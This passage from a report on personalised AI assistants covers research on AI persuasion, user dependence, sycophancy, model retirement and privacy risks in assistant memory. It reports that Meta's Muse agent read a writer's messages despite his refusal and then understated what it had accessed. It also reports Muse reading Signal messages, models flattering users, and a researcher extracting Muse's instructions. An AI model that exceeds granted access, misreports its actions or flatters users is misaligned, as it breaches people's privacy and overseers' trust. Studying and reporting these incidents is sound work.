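If personal data adds so little, an AI should be able to persuade people very well without it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several leading models with proven persuaders, including 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation each and could win up to £1,000. The AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional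 canvassers did. In a separate experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and those who had talked to the AI gave about 15 pence more than those who had talked to a canvasser.

The experiment did not measure the effect of personalisation. The researchers instructed the models to supply information, and did not compare an AI that had a profile of the user with one that didn't. The results are therefore evidence only about how persuasive AI is in general.

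The experiment suggests that profiles have mattered so little because the AI's advantage came from how much it wrote and how fast. The AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its advantage vanished. Its factual claims also fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and across the human and AI groups, the number of claims correlated closely with how much opinions moved.

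Hackenburg and colleagues give several possible reasons, one of which is that a listener who hears more claims is more likely to hear one that persuades her. Making many claims could then substitute for knowing the listener. Suppose there are ten arguments for travel insurance and only one would persuade Maureen. A salesman who has time for three and picks them at random has a 30 per cent chance of using the right one, so a profile that identified it would help him a lot. An AI that makes all ten arguments would not need the profile. By this reasoning, personal data should matter most where space is short, as in an advertisement or a phone notification.

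### Advertisements, donations and heart rates

Several studies have tested short messages, but not all of them isolate the effect of knowing the reader's profile. In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) first had an AI and human experts write advertisements for people with particular personality traits. Readers with those traits chose the AI's version 51.1 per cent of the time, which was no better than chance. In a second study, the AI used general techniques such as appeals to authority or scarcity, without tailoring, and readers preferred its advertisements over the human-written ones 59.1 per cent of the time. Both studies compared AI with human writers, and neither compared a tailored advertisement with a generic one, so the results don't show that tailoring is the weaker method.

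*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) tested tailored charity appeals of at most 280 characters, written by AI and by humans. Readers were sorted into 24 groups by age, gender, politics and religiosity. Each reader saw appeals written for their own group, for everybody, and for a group unlike theirs, and could donate a ten-cent bonus. Tailored appeals did better in one of the two experiments, and wrongly tailored ones did worse in the other. The AI's appeals raised more money than the human ones in both, but the differences were small. If wrong tailoring makes appeals less persuasive, that matters for assistants with long memories, because much of what they remember goes out of date.

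Dalmiere and colleagues had 835 Americans read texts on ten political questions. The texts that GPT-4 tailored to each reader's profile changed opinions no more than a neutral text did. The study didn't include an untailored GPT-4 text for comparison, so the profiles may have made the texts more persuasive, less persuasive or neither.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found practically no difference between AI and human persuaders, at 0.02 standard deviations. It doesn't settle whether knowing a user helps, because only one of its 12 comparisons, the debate experiment by Salvi and colleagues, involved personalisation. Seven of the 12 used single messages, mostly from models older than GPT-4, which probably explains why the result differs from what Hackenburg and colleagues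 found in 2026.

In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people wore a virtual-reality headset that recorded their heart rate and pupil size. Each had four conversations with a chatbot that argued against an opinion they held. In two of these, the system passed the readings to the chatbot. Participants didn't know this until halfway through the session.

People moved towards the chatbot's view in 25 of 47 conversations with the readings and in 12 of 46 without them. The size of the effect again depends heavily on the measure used. The share roughly doubled, from 26 to 53 per cent, a gain of 27 percentage points. The odds increased about 3.2-fold, from 12/34 to 25/22.

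With only 24 people, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere between 1.5 and 6.8. The readings also came with extra instructions to infer the person's state and choose a tone to suit it, so the instructions may explain some of the effect. The chatbot also asked fewer questions and argued more directly when it had the readings, which might persuade people whatever their heart rate. Still, the AI had readings from the listener's body that she hadn't chosen to share, while in the other conversations it could judge her reactions only from what she wrote. The estimated effect was also much larger than that of the demographic facts.

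### Six facts and eight months of memory

Maureen's assistant knows far more about her than a short profile would contain. Perhaps tens of thousands of women share her age, sex, education and politics, and tailoring a message to those traits means guessing that she resembles the average member of that group. Her assistant has her own words about her sister, her money and her fears, and a record of what has persuaded her before. If she ignored three friendly reminders to change her energy supplier, then switched in March after seeing a table of prices, the assistant has some evidence that price comparisons work better on her than reminders.

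The large experiments also did little to test two of the four ways in which personal data could help, because the researchers chose the issue and the conversation took place when the participant signed up for it. A personal assistant can choose both the topic and the time. It can bring up insurance on the evening when Maureen has just read about a cancelled flight, and never mention it if she seems cheerful.

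A personal assistant also has its user's trust, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues note that their persuaders and listeners were strangers and that messages within an existing relationship can be unusually effective. The assistant can also make its case repeatedly. When they surveyed people again five to ten months after a single conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. An assistant that someone talks to every day doesn't need one conversation's effect to last that long, but they leave to future work whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or increase it.

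There are also reasons to expect less from memory. In the 2025 experiments, the models had each participant's own explanation of her view, which is about the most useful information a persuader could have, but it increased their persuasive effect by less than a point. Current memory systems often retrieve the wrong facts or miss that a user has changed her mind. People may also resist an assistant that seems to know too much, as some perhaps did on the first day of Google DeepMind's trial.

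None of the persuasion experiments described here gave an AI months of someone's conversations. The DeepMind trial came closer, but it lasted less than a week. The 0.43-point result is good evidence about an AI that knows someone only from a questionnaire. It doesn't set an upper limit for an assistant that has known someone for months, and the 81.2 per cent result isn't evidence of what such an assistant could do either.

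### Assistants as a defence

The same memory could protect Maureen. Gwern wants his guardian angel to screen messages as a daughter screens his great-aunt's calls. Suppose Maureen gets a text from someone claiming to be her grandson, who says he has lost his phone and needs £600 tonight. Her assistant can tell her that her grandson always calls her Nan and is in the next room. This relies on memory of particular facts, where tailoring seems most reliable, and doesn't need a theory of what moves her. Personal data may therefore be more useful to a defender than to a persuader, at least against fraud.

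Knowing a user can also reduce false alarms when an assistant screens messages for scams. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 messages Maureen receives are scams, and a general filter catches nine of them but also flags 5 per cent of the honest messages. She will get about 59 warnings, 50 of them mistaken, and will soon stop reading them. If knowing her family, bank and doctor lets the assistant cut the mistaken flags to 0.5 per cent, she will get about 14 warnings, nine of them correct.

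Persuasion that looks honest is harder to screen than fraud. Participants in the 2026 experiments could barely tell when a persuader was making false claims. The correlation between the share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate and the feeling that the partner had "lied or made things up" was only 0.05. An assistant could check claims as they arrive, and there would be many false ones to find, since nearly 30 per cent were inaccurate in the most persuasive conditions of the 2025 study. But the many accurate claims would still get through.

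An assistant could therefore also reduce how much text reaches the user, for instance by cutting a 300-word message to its two main points. Limiting the AI to human length and speed reduced its effect by about 4 points, so this might work, though none of these experiments put an assistant between the persuader and the listener. Warnings alone seem less effective. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive. In the headset study, people rated the chatbot as less persuasive once they knew about the sensors, but Wei and colleagues found no clear sign that participants' opinions moved any less. The warning always came halfway through, so its effect is hard to separate from the effects of practice or fatigue.

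Salvi and colleagues suggest going further and having language models write personalised replies to disinformation. Work they cite gives this some support, as conversations with GPT-4 weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories. But these replies are also persuasion, and an assistant that answered everything Maureen read would have a great deal of influence over what she believed. Her doctor is also trying to persuade her when he recommends the flu jab, and she would be worse off if her assistant talked her out of it. A safer screen would point out false claims, hidden senders and invented deadlines, and leave alone honest arguments that are new to her.

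An assistant that screens for persuasion gives users little protection from the company that runs it. The travel insurance offer comes from the assistant Maureen relies on, and the company has no reason to make the assistant flag it. An assistant from another company could check the price and the small print, but she would have to tell two companies about her holiday and her sister's hip.

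## Do people become dependent on or attached to an assistant fitted to them?

Maureen has a good reason to stay with her assistant, because a new one would have to learn about her holidays and her sister's hip from the beginning. After eight months, she asks it to check her energy bills, tells it about her day and says goodnight to it. Her daughter might call this dependence, a word that covers several things that can happen separately.

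Maureen may rely on the assistant in a way that only helps her, as she relies on her glasses. She may lose a skill, such as comparing energy tariffs herself. She may become attached to the assistant and grieve if she lost it. She may also come to treat it as a person, for example by worrying that it will be lonely while she is in Spain. These effects can occur separately. People can be attached to an old car without thinking it has feelings, and a programmer can lose skills by relying on a tool she doesn't like.

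Losing a skill is not always worth worrying about. In *Who's in Charge?*, a study led by the AI company Anthropic, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) point out that drivers with satellite navigation are no worse off for being unable to steer by the stars. In their view, losing a skill disempowers people only if they need it to see the world accurately, to judge by their own values or to act on those values. Maureen can probably stop comparing tariffs without harm, although she would then be unable to notice if the assistant favoured a supplier that paid its developer. It would be more serious if she forgot how to make up with her sister after a quarrel.

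### How memory, persona and agreement could each contribute

Memory makes it harder to switch assistants, and it also gives the user a shared history with the assistant. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a paper on teenagers and companion chatbots, warns that a chatbot that remembers personal details can deepen an emotional bond, and that companies could use memory to make the relationship feel exclusive.

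A consistent persona gives the user something to become attached to. If the assistant has the same voice, jokes and favourite composer every evening, Maureen can miss it in a way she couldn't miss a search engine. The same paper advises developers not to imply that the AI has needs the user must satisfy. Implying this would encourage Maureen's worry about leaving it alone.

An assistant that agrees with people gives them a reason to come back and less reason to ask anyone else. It could also make Maureen worse at dealing with being wrong, because someone who is never contradicted gets no practice at it.

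These mechanisms are plausible, but most chatbot trials don't test them. Researchers often vary the chatbot's voice or the topic of conversation, or compare a chatbot with something else. Only a few have varied what the chatbot knows about the user.

### Two trials that varied personalisation

The larger of them is by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They had 2,028 British adults talk to a version of Llama for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89 per cent finished. They randomly decided whether the model could see a participant's earlier chats, whether the two discussed personal matters or government policy, and how hard the model tried to form a relationship. To control the last of these, they added a fixed pattern of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's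 internal activity as it wrote:

`h_new = h + λ × v`

Here `h` is the activity, `v` is the vector and `λ` is the dose. At a dose of +1, the model joked, claimed feelings and experiences, and confided in the user. At −1 it was cold and formal. The table gives the effects of each choice in percentage points of the rating scale.

| Outcome | Relationship-seeking model rather than avoiding | Memory rather than none | Personal topics rather than political |
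|---|---|---|---|
| How engaging it was | +7.4 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| How helpful it was | No clear effect | No clear effect | −4.3 |
| More like a friend than a tool | +14.5 | +3.0 | +5.7 |
| Impression that AI is conscious | +11.0 | +4.5 | +5.4 |

Memory made people slightly more inclined to treat the AI as a person, but the model's manner had a much larger effect. Its manner also added 6 points to the sadness people felt when conversations ended, whereas memory had little effect on most signs of attachment. Participants whose model had memory rated how well it remembered them at 84 out of 100, against 33 for those whose model had none. But even people whose model had no memory thought it more personalised when it was friendly.

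Akbulut and colleagues also varied personalisation in their five-day trial of relationship advice. People felt closer to the chatbot each day, but those whose chatbot had a memory or a profile felt no closer than the control group. At the end, participants proposed unusual uses for a household object, believing that plausible answers would affect their bonus, while the AI suggested some impossible uses. Personalisation made no clear difference to how many impossible ideas they accepted. The memory group accepted slightly more of the plausible ideas (0.17 standard deviations), but the researchers hadn't planned that comparison or corrected it for the others they made. They designed the trial to detect effects of about 0.3 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed smaller ones.

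After five days of asking a chatbot for advice, the control and memory groups felt less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts. The group whose chatbot worked from a questionnaire stayed as comfortable asking friends and experts as before. The researchers suggest that a chatbot seems more like a confidant when it continues earlier conversations, and more like a machine when it works from a set of facts. This is only one interpretation, and memory can't explain the drop in the control group, whose chatbot had none.

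### Wanting more and liking less

Kirk and colleagues were looking for a pattern that psychologists know from addiction, in which people go on wanting something that they enjoy less and less. On the first day, participants found the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. Ratings of the friendly models then fell by 0.17 points a session and ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19, so the gap at session t was roughly

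`gap(t) = 11 − 0.36 × (t − 1)`

That leaves a gap of about 4 points at the twentieth session. If it kept shrinking at the same rate, it would close in the seventh week. A developer who compared the two models for a day would choose the friendly one and never see the gap narrow. Sadness at parting rose over the month, and rose faster with the friendly models.

The researchers also sorted individuals by whether their liking and their wanting went up or down. About 23 per cent liked the AI less but wanted it more, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependence forming. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking model instead of an avoiding one, one more showed this pattern:

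`number needed to harm = 1 / (p_1 − p_0)`

The friendly models raised the share by about 4 percentage points, from roughly 21 to 25 per cent. Among people who also talked about personal matters, the increase was about 9 points. These figures are less reliable than the averages, because someone whose ratings only fluctuated from week to week would also fall into one of the four groups. The researchers also tested only for an increase. Testing for a change in either direction would put the 4-point result right at the usual threshold for significance.

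### Agreement and the wish to return

Sycophancy has clearer effects than memory. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. The models also sided with the writers of Reddit posts 51 per cent of the time in cases where the forum's readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

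They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with an AI for eight rounds. Those who talked to an agreeable model felt more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or put things right. These participants also trusted the model more and, as Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in the preprint of the same title, were 13 per cent more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions.

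"Dependence" in the title therefore means an intention that people stated after one conversation. The researchers also instructed the other model to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and unjustified, so the experiment compares a flattering model with a critical one. An even-handed adviser would probably produce results somewhere in between.

Cheng and colleagues varied the assistant's agreement with users, not its personalisation. In *Beyond Similarity*, truthful memories of a user roughly doubled the rate of sycophantic answers. Together, the two studies give some evidence that memory leads to agreement and that agreement leads people to come back, but neither experiment followed the same people through both steps.

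Agreement might also narrow people's views. When the agreeable model in Cheng and colleagues' live experiment discussed a quarrel, it was less likely than the other model to mention the other person or their point of view. If Maureen and her sister argue about who should have paid the Spanish hospital, an assistant like that would help Maureen strengthen her own case. But the evidence covers only single conversations about personal disputes, and again the researchers didn't vary personalisation. The worry that agreement narrows views on politics and religion still rests largely on an analogy with recommender systems, and researchers also dispute whether those trap people in "filter bubbles".

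### Time spent and loneliness

The best-known trial of chatbots and loneliness didn't vary personalisation either. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), researchers from MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They assigned each person to one mode (text, neutral voice or expressive voice) and one type of conversation (personal, impersonal or open-ended).

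The differences between these groups were small. On a scale from 1 to 5, people who used the expressive voice ended up 0.11 points less emotionally dependent than those who typed, after adjusting for time spent. Compared with open-ended conversations, personal ones left people 0.03 points lonelier on a scale from 1 to 4, but also slightly less dependent, perhaps because ten minutes on a requested topic such as gratitude was enough for them.

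People who spent longer with the chatbot each day were lonelier at the end of the month, saw less of other people and were more dependent on the chatbot. Participants chose how long to talk, so longer use may have made them lonelier, or becoming lonelier may have left them with more time to talk. The trial can't show which came first because it had no group without a chatbot. Over the month, participants as a whole became very slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less, and Fang and colleagues say that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

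Two other studies give less cause for concern. *Chatbot Companionship* (Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2024) surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that the amount of use did not directly predict loneliness. Neuroticism, social network size and problematic use were better predictors. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) gave one group a companion chatbot and another group word games. Four weeks after the study ended, 14 of the 65 people who responded from the chatbot group had kept using the chatbot, compared with 40 of 65 for the word games. Neither study varied personalisation. The second study shows that not everyone given a companion chatbot gets hooked on it, but it provides little evidence about the few people who seek one out.

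### Rare cases in real conversations

Trials of ordinary people that last a few weeks can easily miss rare, severe cases. Sharma and colleagues looked for such cases in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week of December 2025. Another copy of Claude rated each relevant conversation for signs of trouble on a four-level scale, and more than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's.

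On that scale, mild reliance means checking with the AI out of habit, and severe reliance means being unable to get through the day without it. Mild attachment is a pleasant routine, while a user with severe attachment might say "I don't know who I am without you". Severe attachment and severe reliance each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000, and signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, appeared in about one in 300. The stronger a user's attachment or reliance, the more often the conversation also risked distorting their beliefs or replacing their judgement.

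The worst examples of lost judgement concerned relationships. Some users asked 50 or 100 times in one conversation what to say to a romantic partner, and apparently sent Claude's words unchanged when it told them to. A few came back and expressed regret, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found signs of actual harm to people's beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations, or about 720 of the 1.5 million studied. This is probably an undercount, because people who regret taking advice don't usually go back and say so.

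In a separate set of conversations, users gave more approval than average to those with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment, which fits what Cheng and colleagues found. Sharma and colleagues ran an observational study, saw one conversation at a time and didn't compare personalised with unpersonalised use, so they can't tell whether the man who asked for a script a hundred times had always been unsure of himself.

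### Loss of skill

Experiments on skill are easier to run, because researchers can take the AI away and test people. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports experiments in which 1,222 people did arithmetic or reading comprehension, some with AI help. Those with help gave better answers at first, but once they lost it, they did worse than people who had never had it and gave up more often. Giving up may be the more worrying result, since someone who keeps trying can relearn a method.

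*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people asked for more help with logic puzzles when help was easy to get, and that those who asked did worse after the help ended, possibly in part because weaker solvers ask more. According to the review of earlier work in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), doctors in several centres found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of unassisted colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes over that period may have contributed to the fall.

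The same review describes exceptions. In one study, help improved performance immediately and did no later harm. In a school maths experiment, pupils given unrestricted AI did worse on their own afterwards, but a tutor that guided them through the steps avoided most of that harm. So the harm depends a good deal on whether the assistant leaves the person some of the work.

None of this research varied how personalised the assistant was, and fitting an assistant to its user could increase or reduce dependence. The assistant that dropped the algebra for the boy who hated maths helped him avoid it. An assistant that remembered which equations he solved alone last week could leave the next one to him, which a chatbot with no memory can't do.

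### When the company replaces the assistant

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model in ChatGPT. Many users were furious, and some were heartbroken. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who wrote that GPT-4o had felt "like a friend of my heart" and added, "I cried all morning." OpenAI temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying users, but announced in early 2026 that it would withdraw developers' access in February. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), people protesting under the hashtag #keep4o described GPT-4o as a companion or a substitute therapist, and its successors as cold and robotic.

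Grief was only part of users' reaction. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts and found signs of an emotional bond in 402 (27 per cent). Other users had built their work around the model and complained of losing it without notice, or objected to having no choice. One wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted a much larger collection of posts and found enough complaints about notice, pace and replacements to make them a separate theme. People who post under a protest hashtag are the most upset, so these findings don't describe ChatGPT's users in general.

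People became attached to GPT-4o, a shared model, so attachment doesn't require a model trained for the individual user. Its memory may have contributed for some users, but nobody tested this by varying it. Replacing a more closely fitted assistant would be more disruptive. If everything the assistant has learned about Maureen is stored as ordinary text, a new model can read it on the first day, though it may not sound the same. If the developer has trained an adapter on her, the adapter works only with the old model's parameters, and she has to wait while the company trains another. Lange, who argues that developers owe users a duty of care, regards a company's power to change a companion relationship unilaterally as a distinct source of wrong.

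A company can't promise to run every model indefinitely, and sometimes it should withdraw one, as OpenAI did with the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025. If the flattery is part of what users love, their attachment makes the fault harder to correct, and *Empathy Is Not What Changed* mentions a researcher who considers such attachment a safety problem for that reason. This is a reason to withdraw a model slowly, with plenty of notice and a period when the old and new models are both available, rather than overnight.

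### Companionship as a reasonable choice

Many people want this kind of company. A survey that Kirk and colleagues ran before their trial found that a third of British adults had used AI for companionship, social contact or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general assistants such as ChatGPT. A widower who talks about football with an assistant every evening may know full well that it is a program. If nobody else is awake at two in the morning, the assistant isn't taking the place of a friend. Part of the general argument for autonomy is also that adults are entitled to spend their time in ways that others find sad.

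The four-week trial found that relationship-seeking AI produced no measurable gain or loss in emotional or social health. Ordinary pastimes such as watching football probably wouldn't improve most people's scores on a depression questionnaire either. The trial assigned people to AI companionship at random, so it is weak evidence about those who would choose it because they are lonely. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to a person or an AI isn't harmful in itself.

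The argument from choice is weakest for children, and for people who no longer enjoy what they keep going back to. It also assumes that users know what they are choosing. In Cheng and colleagues' preprint, participants called the agreeable model "objective" and "fair" about as often as they did the critical one.

### Design measures and laws

Several measures could limit dependence and still leave the widower his football. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* proposes that developers let users see, delete and reset what an assistant remembers, and leave without the assistant pleading with them to stay. Developers can also turn down the simulated feelings, since people given cooler models in Kirk and colleagues' trial came to like them more. Erickson would keep engagement as a business goal but rank it below the user's interests. Changing only the tone seems to do little about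 the effects of agreement, because flattering advice had the same effect on people's judgement in a friendly or a machine-like style. Telling people that the advice came from an AI didn't weaken the effect either.

That last result matters because disclosure is central to the American laws on companion chatbots. New York's took effect in November 2025. It covers systems that simulate a continuing relationship, and its definition includes remembering earlier sessions to personalise later ones. Companies must remind users that they aren't talking to a human, both at the start and at least every three hours in a long session, and must have a procedure for users who express thoughts of suicide. California's law took effect in January 2026. It requires a similar procedure, a notice where a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human, and a reminder every three hours for users the company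 knows to be minors. It also lets people injured by a violation sue.

A suicide procedure could save lives among the one in 300. Few others will see the three-hour reminder. The heaviest user in the MIT and OpenAI trial averaged under 28 minutes a day, although devoted users of companion apps talk for much longer. New York's new law for minors will go further by banning flattery. None of these laws requires a company to give users notice before it retires a companion.

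## Who else can get at what a personal assistant knows?

Someone who says goodnight to her assistant every evening has probably told it things she hasn't told her family. The company that runs the assistant stores some of this information so the assistant can use it later. The company's staff may then read it, a thief may steal it, a court may demand it, or the assistant may include it in an email to a stranger.

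### What the assistant stores

Outsiders rarely see an assistant's memory, but European law entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them. Dash, Das and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, asked regular ChatGPT users to request their histories and donate them. Of the 80 who did, 65 had memory entries, 2,050 in all. The researchers searched the message before each entry for words such as "remember" or "save" and found them in only 84 cases. ChatGPT had created the other 96 per cent without any request they could detect.

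GPT-4o classified 28 per cent of the entries as containing personal data under EU law, and 7 per cent as containing data that the law specially protects, such as facts about health or religion. More than half of participants (54 per cent) had at least one entry of the specially protected kind. OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to store sensitive details unless the user asks. The labels are approximate, since GPT-4o agreed with human annotators on these legal categories 74 per cent of the time. The 28 per cent figure may also be too low, because EU law counts any information about an identifiable person as personal data, and almost every entry in someone's own account meets that definition.

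GPT-4o also found psychological detail in 52 per cent of the entries, most often the user's wishes and goals. Two entries recorded facts that a bank or pharmacy would not normally have on file: one user had been feeling lonely despite having friends and family, and another relied heavily on ChatGPT's advice because they had little money and limited access to doctors.

GPT-4o judged 77 per cent of the entries to be direct statements or paraphrases of what people had written and 9 per cent to have weak support or none, though it had no access to uploaded files. One participant asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana. That guess is harmless, but a similar one in a medical record could do damage. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, examined 179,057 ChatGPT conversations from 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan,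 where many people use chatbots in place of doctors they can't reach or afford. About 21 per cent of the conversations contained personal health data. The study found that memory tended to turn passing symptoms into lasting traits. A man who spent one bad week asking about poor sleep and a racing heart might have "suffers from anxiety" in his profile a year later.

They also found that ChatGPT created over 95 per cent of entries without a request, which supports Dash and colleagues' result. But both studies counted the separate notes that ChatGPT used to save, and OpenAI redesigned the memory after the researchers collected their data. The background process that now writes the profile doesn't wait for a request, so the share of unrequested material has probably not fallen. The share of sensitive material could have risen or fallen.

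An assistant may also keep records on people who have never used it. Tom's Guide's *Meta Muse can keep files on people who have never used it* describes instructions that Karan Joshi, an independent security researcher, got Muse to copy out. They set up an hourly process that can create a page for every person in the user's life, including relatives, colleagues and people the user follows online. Each page can cover facts, shared history and ways to strengthen the relationship. The instructions tell Muse to leave a gap rather than invent a detail. Meta says that other users can't access this information, and that Muse needs it to recognise, for example, that an invoice came from the plumber who worked on the bathroom. If Maureen used Muse, it might keep a page on her sister that mentions the sister's broken hip, and the sister would have no obvious way to see or correct it.

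### Why a joined profile is worse than scattered records

Maureen's bank knows what she spends, her pharmacy knows what medicines she takes, and her airline knows when she will be away. A personal assistant may have all of this information, along with how she feels about it.

Joining facts makes it easier to identify the person they describe. If the facts are unrelated, the number of people who fit all of them is roughly

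`people left = N × f_1 × f_2 × ... × f_k`

where N is the size of the population and each f is the share of people who fit one fact. Suppose Britain has 400,000 women aged 68 and one in 20 of them is a retired teacher, which leaves 20,000. If the profile also mentions her town of 50,000 people, in a country of 69 million, about 14 women are left. Only one of them is likely to have a sister who broke her hip in Spain. Removing Maureen's name from the profile would therefore do little to hide her.

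A joined profile is also more useful to a criminal. When a fraudster texted Maureen pretending to be her grandson, her assistant could catch the lie because the text didn't call her Nan, as the boy always does. A fraudster who had stolen the assistant's memory would have written "Nan" and waited for an evening when the boy was away. Paul (2026) warns in *The Memory Heist* that such profiles could help criminals blackmail people, impersonate them or get past security questions, and reckons that AI memories hold more information than most password managers.

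Scattered records are not necessarily less likely to leak. If ten companies each hold one piece of Maureen's life, and each has a 1 per cent chance of a leak in a given year, the chance that at least one of them leaks is

`1 − 0.99^10 = 0.096`

or nearly 10 per cent. The chance that all ten leak is practically nil, unless one fault affects them all. A single company holding everything has only a 1 per cent chance of a leak, but that leak exposes everything. A large developer may also guard its records better than a small pharmacy does. However, the assistant's profile doesn't replace the other ten records, because the bank and the pharmacy still keep theirs, so Maureen now runs both risks.

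### The developer's own use

The company that runs an assistant already has access to what users tell it. Meta trains its AI on conversations with its assistant, Muse, unless the user opts out, and OpenAI can use chats to choose advertisements. The company may also get data that the user never typed into the assistant. Jason Aten, a journalist at *Inc.*, was texting his podcast co-host about new iPhones when Muse offered to research a column about them. According to TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission*, he remembered explicitly refusing it access to his messages. Muse told him it had seen only notifications, but Aten found that it was copying his computer's message database to Meta's servers and had reached row 187,462. Tom's Hardware's *Meta's Muse AI agent accused of accessing sensitive user data* reports that a Meta executive, David Singleton, replied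 with posts that appeared to blame Aten, and that it was unclear how Muse had gained access. This is Aten's own account, and the row number doesn't show how many messages Meta received.

Stronger evidence comes from tests that Reuters ran with the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, and staff at Signal, a messaging service that encrypts messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta's Muse AI Accessed Signal Messages in Tests*, Muse read Signal messages on Android phones through its permission to see notifications, and on a Mac through accessibility and screenshot tools. The iPhone blocked the same requests. Muse read the messages after the device had decrypted them for its owner, so it didn't break the encryption. Someone who writes to a friend on Signal therefore can't be sure that only the friend will read the message.

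In Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*, Meta calls such cases isolated incidents and says Muse can reach other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant. A Meta employee found that Muse had access to Android notifications by default, but Google said users must grant that access deliberately. Either way, a person who taps "allow" during setup probably doesn't expect the app to read her sister's messages. In November Apple added tighter controls to a test version of its Mac software, but permissions that users had already granted stay in force.

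Employees may see some of this information too. TechRadar reports that Meta is considering having people handle some of the phone calls that Muse makes for users, so a stranger could end up calling a clinic about a user's test result.

The Insider's *ИИ-агент Meta Muse без ведома пользователей читал их сообщения в Signal* reports that Ireland's data protection regulator got X, Elon Musk's social network, to stop training AI on information that its agent, Grok Bot, had gathered but that belonged to people who had never signed up for it. This included holiday photographs that someone had sent to a friend who used the agent.

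### Accidental publication

In October 2026 the security firm Claroc found more than 6,800 conversations that Muse users had shared by link. The users presumably meant to share them only with the people they gave the link to. Muse put each conversation's title in its web address, and public records of internet addresses preserved it, so anyone who searched those records could find the pages.

Claroc opened a few hundred of the shared pages. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta's Muse AI Under Fire After Researchers Uncover 6,800 Share Links*, they included a small-business owner's loan application, a bank fraud alert with part of an account number, and a calendar showing when dozens of employees would be on holiday. Claroc found no evidence that anyone had misused the pages, but it had monitored only one way of searching for them.

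Infobae's *Investigadores hallaron más de 6.800 chats privados de la IA Muse* (2026) reports that Claroc told Meta about the problem on 8 October and, according to Claroc's co-founder, received no reply. Users were still creating new pages on the last day Claroc checked. On 20 October, after press coverage, Meta confirmed that it had paused sharing while it considered changes. Engadget's *Meta suspends Muse chats sharing feature after it left private details exposed* reports that by then Claroc could no longer open a sample of the links.

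Other companies had already made similar mistakes. In 2025 shared ChatGPT conversations turned up in Google's search results, and OpenAI withdrew the option that had allowed it. Google later indexed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, the chatbot from Musk's xAI. Earlier that year, users posted medical details and vet's bills showing their home addresses on a public feed in Meta's previous AI app, according to City AM's *Inside the privacy risks of Meta’s new AI app*. Meta replied that chats were private by default and took four steps to publish.

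An assistant's memory makes sharing a chat riskier, because its answers can contain facts that the user never typed in that conversation. For example, a woman who shares a chat about her holiday plans with her walking group may check her own messages for anything private but overlook a line about her heart tablets in the assistant's reply.

### Breaches

In August 2026 researchers at the website Cybernews found 17.6 million files that 302.ai had left open to anyone on the internet. The Hong Kong company is a middleman that gives customers access to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other models through one service. According to Cybernews' *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files*, the files included over 144,000 chat logs, some with birth dates and home addresses, and customer-support conversations from a maker of sex dolls.

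The researchers found the files on 2 August and told the company on 11 August. By 8 September the files were no longer accessible. Cybernews has no evidence that criminals took them, and 302.ai had not answered its request for comment. A customer who chose Claude because she trusted Anthropic could still have had her conversations exposed, because she reached Claude through a company with weaker security.

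Access to an agent can also give an intruder more than a copy of its chats would. Infobae reported that in late September a researcher found a flaw that let any application on a user's computer take full control of her Muse account, and that Meta fixed it within hours of the news coming out. An intruder with that control could read the user's past conversations and future email, and write to people in her name.

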